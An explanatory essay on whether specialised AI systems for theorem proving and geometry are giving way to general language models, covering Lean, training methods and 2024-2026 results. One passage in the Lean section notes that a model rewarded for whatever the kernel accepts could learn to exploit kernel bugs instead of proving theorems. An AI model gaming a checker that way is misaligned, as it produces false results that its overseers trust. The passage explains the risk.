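# Are Specialised AI Systems Merging into General Models? Theorem Proving, Geometry and Language

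## What specialised, general and unified systems are

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six hard problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, each worth seven points. In July 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested two AI systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs written in a programming language for mathematics, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, which works only on plane geometry, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four complete solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

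Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the systems' solutions under the contest's rules. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest of the year, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. The conditions differed from the contest's, however. People first translated the problems by hand into formal languages that the systems could read. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 finished 19 seconds after receiving its translated problem, while AlphaProof took up to three days on some of its problems.

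Both were specialised systems, meaning that their developers had built the training, the input format or the search procedure for one kind of task. For example, AlphaGeometry 2's input language cannot express inequalities or problems about n points for arbitrary n, so the system cannot solve some olympiad geometry problems however much computing time it gets. A general model is one set of trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does) meant for many kinds of task. It is usually a large language model, such as Google's Gemini. People use "unified" more loosely, either for a single model that covers many domains or for several models packaged behind one interface.

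By 2026 general language models were doing much of the work for which Google DeepMind had needed two separate systems, often with only a proof-checking program attached. An early sign of this came in 2024, when the company also tried a third system on the same six problems. This system was built on Gemini, reasoned in ordinary language and did not need the problems translated. Google DeepMind published no score for it and wrote only that the results "showed great promise".

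### Formal and informal proof

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose. A mathematician or another model has to read it to check whether it is right, and either can miss a mistake. A formal proof is written in a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Most systems in this field use Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013.

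According to Lean's tutorial, a computer can help with a theorem by finding a proof or by verifying one that someone else has found. Lean has some automation for finding proofs, but it is mainly a tool for verifying them. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) states that Lean is not AI, but that people can build AI on top of it.

A very small example comes from overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers:

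```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim named `two_eq_two`. The statement follows the colon, and the proof follows `:= by`. Here `sorry` takes the place of the proof. Lean accepts it for any statement, even a false one, but issues a warning. Mathematicians use `sorry` to build long proofs from the top down, as Lean's tutorial recommends. They write an outline with `sorry` in every gap, check that the steps fit together, and then fill the gaps. This theorem can be finished by replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves an equation whose two sides evaluate to the same thing.

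Real proofs are far longer and draw on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to Rothgang, Mathlib contains about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. Software generated many of these entries. A person or a model proving something new can cite any of them.

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel. When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, some of which may be unsound. In particular, a theorem can look finished in the editor while an earlier theorem it relies on still contains `sorry`. Lean implements `sorry` through a special axiom, documented in the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*. The command `#print axioms` can therefore detect it, because it lists every axiom that a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. For a sound proof, the list normally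 contains at most three standard axioms.

The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem says. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a translator declares a variable to be a natural number when it should be an integer, the result can be a different theorem, perhaps a trivial one, and the kernel will still accept a proof of it. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, treats autoformalisation (machine translation of a statement or proof from prose into a formal language) as a problem of specification. The output has to compile and keep the original meaning, but a compiler can test only whether it compiles.

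The kernel is also software, and it has bugs. Lean's maintainers fixed two in July 2026, either of which could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar found the other, which was worse because it worked even against comparator, the tool that the maintainers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An honest mathematician is very unlikely to trigger either bug by accident. But the Lean Language Reference lists unreviewed AI-generated proofs under "malicious", and this caution is reasonable because if a developer trains a model to produce whatever the kernel accepts, the training rewards an exploit as much as a proof.

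### Some terms from machine learning

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. A language model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For its 2024 work, the AlphaProof team needed far more formal problems than people had ever written, so it fine-tuned Gemini to translate a million problem statements from English into Lean, as Thomas Hubert of Google DeepMind explained in a briefing covered in Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*. The team was therefore already using a general model to help build a specialised one. It makes sense that the team trusted Gemini to translate the training problems but relied on people for the six contest problems, since a mistranslated training problem can often still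 serve as an exercise, while solving a mistranslated contest problem would earn no points.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely, so the result depends on the quality of the scores. When a program can compute the score reliably, researchers call it a checkable (or verifiable) reward. Formal proofs provide about the clearest reward of this kind, because the kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. AlphaProof learned from its own proofs that Lean had accepted. A person or another model has to score informal proofs, which is slower, less reliable, or both.

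A harness is everything around a model, including the prompts, the tools and the loop that decides what to do with each answer. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe a simple one. To translate a geometry problem into their system's language, they showed Gemini a few dozen example translations, asked it for a translation five times, and then asked it to combine the five into a final answer. Without changing any weights, they translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 that their language could express. A result credited to "the model" may therefore be partly due to the loop around it.

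Results in this field often come as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of falling within 32 attempts. Chervonyi and colleagues give a real case, from 26 olympiad problems that need extra points added to the figure. With a single attempt per problem and no search, their language model and its symbolic engine (a program that derives facts by fixed rules) solved two. With 32 attempts they solved nine. (The team had to switch on random sampling for this, since otherwise all 32 attempts would have been identical.)

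Pass@1 measures success in a single attempt, while pass@32 measures success in at least one of 32, so the two figures are not directly comparable, though people fairly often treat them as if they were. A high pass@32 is useful where a checker can pick out the attempt that worked, because the failed attempts then use only computing time. If the proofs are informal, someone still has to find the correct one.

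### Four things that "convergence" can mean

The claim that specialised systems are converging on general models can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them.

Convergence can mean that the systems have the same architecture, which is the layout of the computation (how many layers, what each computes, how information passes between them) before training sets the weights. Nearly all the learned parts of the systems here are transformers, the design behind modern language models, so in this sense convergence had largely happened before 2024.

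It can mean that systems share a training recipe, with similar stages in a similar order and a similar kind of reward. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement-learning method that the same laboratory had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. Systems that share a recipe can still be separate models, as a chess program and a theorem prover are, and can differ in how general they are. A developer who pretrains a language model and then rewards it only for Lean proofs gets a trained prover, a model whose training aimed mainly at writing formal proofs. Rewarding the same language model for proofs, computer code and many other tasks may instead produce a general model.

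The third meaning is that the same set of weights handles geometry, algebra and correspondence. This is the strong claim, and it seems to be what most people mean when they say that specialised systems are disappearing.

Last, it can mean that the systems are parts of the same product. A user types a problem into one box, and several models, a router and a proof checker may share the work behind it. The user may be unable to tell this apart from a system with shared weights. The 2024 olympiad result was a loose example, because Google DeepMind reported it as the score of a "combined AI system", though the two parts had separate weights and took input in different languages.

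AlphaGeometry 2 shows that two systems can share an architecture without sharing weights. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), it combines a symbolic engine, which cannot introduce new objects into a figure, with a language model that suggests points to add. The team built the language model with Gemini's architecture and training software. Google DeepMind says it trained the model from scratch on geometry, so the model kept nothing that Gemini had learned from text. The announcement's phrase "based on Gemini" could lead readers to assume otherwise.

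The research described in the full paper did use some inherited weights. Chervonyi and colleagues trained models in three ways. They trained some from scratch on text in the system's own geometry language, and others from scratch with diagrams as an extra input. For the third method, they took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) that had already been trained on mathematics and fine-tuned it on the same geometry data. The team reports that adding such models to the search raised the number of problems solved. On its own, however, the fine-tuned model did no better on 50 olympiad problems than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Its error was lower at first, but the two models had the same error after training on 200 billion tokens (the word-like fragments in which a model reads text).

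That is weak evidence against the idea that broad knowledge always helps. The team could generate about 300 million synthetic theorems, and the head start that broad knowledge gives matters least when training data is almost unlimited.

### Three views of where this leads

On the first view, a single general model trained on many domains at once learns to do everything the specialised systems did, and developers stop building those systems. On the second, a general model reads the problem, plans the work, and calls specialised systems for the steps they still do better or more cheaply. On the third, developers keep training specialists separately and then merge them into one model. They do this either by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another, or by weight merging, which combines the parameters of several trained models arithmetically, without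 training on their outputs.

A general model that uses Lean still fits the first view, because Lean's kernel checks proofs but doesn't find them. If the model passes a hard lemma to a trained prover, or a figure to a symbolic engine that works out the angles, it fits the second view. The first and third views both end in a single set of weights but differ on how those weights came about.

Which view is right depends largely on transfer, the change in performance on one domain that comes from training on another. If practice in formal proof makes a model better at code and informal mathematics, there is a strong reason to train everything together. If it makes the model worse at them, training separate specialists looks sensible, and the question becomes whether their skills survive merging. Efficiency also matters, mostly in deciding between the first two views. A general model may solve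 every geometry problem that a symbolic engine solves but do so less efficiently, in which case a developer would keep the engine for its efficiency.

Head-to-head scores are weaker evidence on these questions than they seem. Jiang and colleagues warn that even the results of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 are not interchangeable, because the two systems differed in target language, translation procedure, library, computing budget and unit of evaluation. Any of these differences can also distort a comparison between a general model and a trained prover. If the general model wins, its training data still matters. If it trained on thousands of proofs from an earlier specialist, its score would seem to support the first view even though its history fits the third.

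## The case for one general model

The usual starting point for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Over a single research project, the amount available looks roughly fixed, so researchers improve a system by building in human knowledge of the domain. A little later, far more computation is available, and a simpler method that can use it does better.

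### The bitter lesson, premise by premise

Sutton based the lesson on four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

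His examples come from four fields. Chess researchers spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision used to define edges and other features by hand, but modern neural networks do much better without these hand-defined features.

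In the second premise, Sutton concedes a good deal to people who build specialised systems. His argument depends mostly on the third, which four success stories can't establish as a general law, since he did not look for fields where built-in knowledge kept helping. The vision example also supports it less clearly than the others because, as he noted, modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Vision therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that researchers should build in less knowledge, rather than none.

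Sutton's conclusion also does not imply the one-model view, because he wrote about general methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. The 1997 chess machine ran on special hardware and did nothing but play chess. AlphaProof relied on search and learning, the two techniques Sutton recommends, and was still a specialised system, so building trained provers is consistent with his essay.

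Supporters of one general model have to add a step to the argument for general methods, roughly that the border around a domain is itself a piece of human knowledge. A team that decides geometry needs its own language and engine is guessing where the useful knowledge stops. A wrong guess can leave the system unable to attempt some problems, such as the olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot express. A model trained on everything doesn't depend on such a guess. But Sutton's history doesn't show whether training on other subjects helps with geometry, which is an empirical question about transfer.

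### Bubeck's claim and the economic case

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said on the company's podcast that its training methods are general rather than specific to mathematics, so progress in other sciences should follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. He argued that a proof can take hours or days of consistent reasoning, and one mistake anywhere ruins it, so a model that can write long proofs must have learned to notice and repair its own errors. In his view, that skill should also be useful in biology or materials science. He compared this to schools teaching mathematics to students who will never write proofs for a living.

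Bubeck was describing his employer's unpublished methods, so outsiders can't check the premise. Even if it is true, it shows only that the training recipe is shared. He also said that mathematics has practical advantages as a benchmark, because its problems are clearly stated and their answers can be checked. That is a reason to expect slower progress in sciences that lack these advantages.

The economic case for a general model is that its developer can spread the cost of training over every use, and so can afford a far larger training run. The developer of a specialised system has to recover that cost from one field, and few people will pay much for olympiad geometry. An improvement made to a general model for one group of customers may also help the others. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, described the benefit to users after OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026. He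 wrote that everyone would soon be able to use the model behind them for any problem in life, however mundane, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

There is some evidence that developers share costs in this way. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the reinforcement-learning system behind the company's 2025 olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The system had also helped train a programming model that took second place in a contest where it wrote code for nearly ten hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Again, Tworek described a shared training system, which does not necessarily mean shared weights. The economic case is also about the cost of development, so a symbolic engine could still be cheaper to run.

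### The 2025 olympiad and the meaning of "general"

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 points, two language models scored higher without using either system. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six IMO problems perfectly and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose within the 4.5-hour limit. The contest's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria they used for the students' work.

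OpenAI reported the same score, also on five problems, for an experimental model that worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet access and no tools. Three former IMO winners graded its proofs independently, but OpenAI ran the test itself. The Decoder reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal before the end of 2025 below 20%, though under slightly stricter criteria.

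These results are good evidence that olympiad mathematics no longer needs a formal language or a symbolic engine. They show less clearly what a general model can do. Luong and Lockhart state that Google DeepMind gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, as well as a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Its instructions also included hints on approaching IMO problems. MathArena, which tests publicly available models on new contest problems, scored the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.5% on the same six problems. The Deep Think version scored 83%.

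Nobody outside Google knows how much of that gap comes from the extra training and how much from the parallel search, the collection of solutions or the hints. The result supports the one-model view fairly well if most of the gap comes from parallel search, which Google can apply to any subject. But if most of it comes from the theorem-proving data and the solutions, the entry was partly a specialised system built on general weights. Extra training in mathematics is arguably compatible with generality if the same weights then serve everyone else, but Google promised its testers and subscribers only "a version of this Deep Think model", which may not have the same weights as the medal-winning entry.

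OpenAI made the stronger claim and gave less evidence for it. Its researcher Alexander Wei said the model was a general reasoning system that the company had not built for this task. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how the architecture differed from earlier models, what each problem cost, what data OpenAI had used, and how well the results would carry over to other sciences. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not disclosed those details. Official grading doesn't settle such questions either, since the IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct but did not review the model or the process behind them.

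### A more controlled comparison: o1-ioi and o3

In early 2025, OpenAI published a comparison that looks almost like a test of Sutton's premises, though it now matters as history. It concerns programming contests, where a program can score the answers, as in formal proof. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two systems descended from o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

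The specialised one was o1-ioi, which OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. The team continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Split each contest problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and sample 10,000 programs for each.
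2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, tuned on problems from earlier years.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The more general system was an early version of o3. OpenAI gave it further reinforcement learning but no procedure of this kind. For each IOI problem, OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

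| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 1807 (no selection procedure) | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and rates its competitors. The IOI score was out of 600, and a gold medal required about 360 points.

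These numbers fit Sutton's second premise well. The hand-made procedure added about 400 points to the Codeforces rating, much more than the extra coding practice did, and nearly 60 points at the IOI. A large part of the Codeforces gain came from simply discarding programs that failed the public tests. The further-trained model, o3, then beat the whole arrangement, which fits his fourth premise. It had also learned part of the procedure for itself. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its output with that of the fast one.

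But the comparison changed several things at once. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that took the IOI test also had newer training data. It took that test after the event, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. OpenAI did not report o3's score with the hand-made procedure added, which would test Sutton's third premise. The experiment shows that more training helped more than clever selection did, but not that clever selection had become useless.

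Later work suggests that hand-made strategies still help, at least with weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and added a procedure much like OpenAI's earlier one. It samples many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in rotation. They report a gold medal on the 2025 IOI problems, the first for an open-weight model. So developers may use a hand-made strategy when they can't do a larger training run, which is more or less what Sutton would predict.

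### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

In 2026 the evidence moved from contest problems to unsolved ones. In May, OpenAI said that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. The company said outside mathematicians had reviewed the result, as Shein (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Several groups of mathematicians have since published work that builds on it.

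The ten results of August come closest to what the one-model view predicts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found new results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. One was a construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite permutations cannot approximate. Mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether any existed. The same model then translated each argument into Lean, though OpenAI's staff helped with the manuscripts and the formalisation. In 2024, the prose reasoning and the formal proofs had come from different systems.

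OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. That excludes the cost of developing Astra and of attempting the problems it failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each. The ability may not be limited to one laboratory's internal model. thezvi quotes a report that two models already on sale, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, have since proved in ordinary chat sessions that non-sofic groups exist, but by then the people asking knew that a proof could be found.

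SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI published the Lean files for all ten and that its repository lists no remaining uses of `sorry`. Anyone can therefore rerun the check, but a reader still has to compare the formal statements with the manuscripts.

#### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of a much larger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with the speed becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI's result is that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and has an outside force acting on it. The official problem statement allows such a force.

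OpenAI said that the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that solving the problem cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). About 10,000 agents running on that model worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The two models that shared the work were both language models, and OpenAI mentions no trained prover. With so many agents, it is harder to tell how much of the work the model did and how much the system coordinating them did.

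The outside checks are encouraging but incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper do not match, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on work that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had done on related equations. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of this work before it was published.

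#### The 722 manuscripts

A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, which makes them better evidence about the model itself than Navier–Stokes is. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some of the best-known results, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, were exceptions to the single-prompt procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

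Most of this has had little outside checking. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation shortly after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which would explain why that title says 719 rather than 722. It has also revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them, and its role seems to have been to advise on how to publish. OpenAI did not release the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified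 until others can use the model and replicate the results.

On 26 October, OpenAI also released a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with that proof and first wants to be convinced that it is correct, so for now it is only a company claim.

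The most thoroughly checked result of this kind comes from a competitor, Anthropic. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, using an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent proof checkers. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics.

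#### How often the models fail

Readers learn little about a model's failures from a list of the problems it solved. OpenAI disclosed that it posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 families, but it chose both the problems and which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom instead fixed the problems in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 of Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each AI had to prove or disprove them in Lean, on its own, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. That is remarkable for questions no mathematician had answered, but it is far from being able to solve any problem it is given.

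A low success rate does little to weaken the case for one general model, provided that specialised systems do no better. A more serious gap is that every result here is in mathematics or a neighbouring theoretical subject, so a trained prover with enough computing power might in principle have produced the same results. The main reason to credit a general model is that Astra was on its way to becoming an ordinary product, which customers would use for everything else. The stronger model behind the Navier–Stokes result has no such public record, so outsiders can rely only on OpenAI's claim that it is general.

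### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against a single general model would be a specialised system that kept beating general models at the same total cost, by a margin that did not shrink as the general models improved. Developers still think specialising is worthwhile. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete pipeline for turning language models into contest programmers, with selected problems, synthetic examples, reinforcement learning and a refinement procedure for use during the contest. This is close to the o1-ioi recipe, even though OpenAI had reported a year and a half earlier that o3 made that recipe's selection procedure unnecessary. The useful comparison would be between a model specialised this way and a general model of the same size and computing budget.

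If Sutton is right, hand-made strategies should help less as models improve. If they helped the newest models as much as they helped o1, that would be a problem for his view. Tests that put general models in a simple loop with Lean bear directly on this.

The case for one general model would also be weaker if the general models are less general than their makers say. OpenAI might reveal, for example, that its internal model was trained on large numbers of proofs from a separate prover, or that heavy training on mathematics had made it worse at other work, so customers were getting a different model. In either case the proofs would still be valid, but there would be much less reason to expect a single model to replace the specialists.

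The laboratories' choices about what to build are also informative, because they know far more about their models than anyone else does. In their announcement of Gemini's gold medal, Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google DeepMind was still making progress on AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and that it expected the most useful systems to combine fluent language with verified reasoning. If the company is still funding separate provers several years from now, they are presumably still useful for some work that its general models don't do well enough.

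## The case for a general model that calls specialised systems

People who expect a general model to call specialised systems can accept that general models will keep improving. They claim only that another program will still do some steps more reliably or with much less computation, so a sensible planner gives it those steps, just as an accountant who can do long division still uses a spreadsheet.

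### How a tool call works

A general model can use specialised systems through tool calling. A developer gives the model a written description of each available tool and a format for requests. When the model writes a request in that format, the software around the model (the harness) runs the tool and adds its output to the text the model reads next. Because the model only writes requests and reads results, it doesn't need information about how the tool works internally.

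Here is a small example in Lean. Suppose a model is proving something about a natural number n, and one step of its plan subtracts 1 and later adds it back. The model states the step as a theorem and calls `omega`, a Lean procedure that settles simple statements about whole numbers:

```lean
theorem step (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  omega
```

The call fails, and `omega` returns a message that it could not prove the goal, with a possible counterexample. The trouble is n = 0, where Lean's subtraction gives 0 and the left side comes to 1. The model can repair the step by adding an assumption:

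```lean
theorem step (n : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ n) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  omega
```

This version can be proved, but wherever the plan uses the theorem, the model now has to show that n is at least 1 or handle n = 0 separately. The tool did the arithmetic, and the model had to work out what the failure meant for the proof.

Many failures are less informative. If a solver runs out of time, the statement may be false, or true but hard to prove, and the model has to guess whether to rephrase it, split it up or drop it.

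Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe a research system that works this way on a larger scale. Its informal half, Rethlas, runs on GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI. It goes roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 tries out examples and counterexamples, then proposes several ways to split the problem into subgoals.
2. When it needs a known result, it queries Matlas, a search engine that the team built over about 13.6 million statements from mathematical papers.
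3. It tries to prove the subgoals. If every plan fails, it looks for obstacles that the failures have in common and draws up new plans.
4. A separate agent, also running on GPT-5.4, checks the finished proof and sends back objections until it finds no more.
5. Another system, Archon, translates the proof into Lean and fills any gaps.

The team used this arrangement to solve, with essentially no human involvement, a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Matlas found a key result that the proof needed. On a question about algebraic groups, Rethlas found a proof, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a later model that the team used through its website, gave a completely wrong one. This suggests good tools can make up for an older model. But it is only one question, and Rethlas differs from the website in its instructions and checking loop as well as its search engine.

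### Exactness

A language model has some chance of error at every step, so a longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake. If each of 1,000 steps is right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the whole argument is right with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that rereads its own work will do better, though it is hard to know by how much. Lean's kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, so a long proof that it accepts is as trustworthy as a short one.

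The kernel's answer is exact only for the question it receives, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The same post examines the October release from OpenAI. Of about 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

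Checking the statement can also be a large job. In October the startup Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the indivisible building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines of code. Xena points out that the statement alone rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author reports having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

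Bugs in the checker are a smaller but real worry. After the two kernel bugs of July, Lean's maintainers fixed three more soundness issues that AI testing had found, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Running a second, independent checker gives only limited protection against a malicious proof. Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in an outside checker at the same time, according to the Lean Language Reference.

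Outside mathematics, the exactness argument applies to only some specialised tools, including compilers, databases and programs that verify software. It does not apply to protein or weather models, which are neural networks. Their outputs are also estimates, though they may be much more accurate than a language model's. The argument partly applies to chess engines, which follow the rules exactly but only estimate who is winning.

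### Cost

When a checker can recognise a correct answer, a weak model can keep trying until it finds one. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a solution is c/p. If a large model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a solution costs $2 on average, while a small model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time averages $1 per solution. The small model loses this advantage on problems it can never solve and wherever no checker exists.

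Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* makes this argument for a trained prover that uses only about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token. The company puts its cost at about $4 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from a university contest. It estimates $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved slightly fewer problems, and gives $54–68 for Aleph Prover, which ranked higher. The figures for the other two systems therefore come from a competitor. They show that costs vary widely among specialists, but because all three systems are provers, they can't show that a specialist is cheaper than a general model.

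Cybersecurity offers a closer comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is a variant of Google's small general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for finding and repairing security flaws. On CWE-Bench, which tests repairs, it succeeded on 47.2% of first attempts, against 47.8% for a leading larger model that Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* does not name. Google says its model is significantly cheaper on this test but gives no price. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in C and C++ code, Flash Cyber scored 86.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, according to SiliconANGLE.

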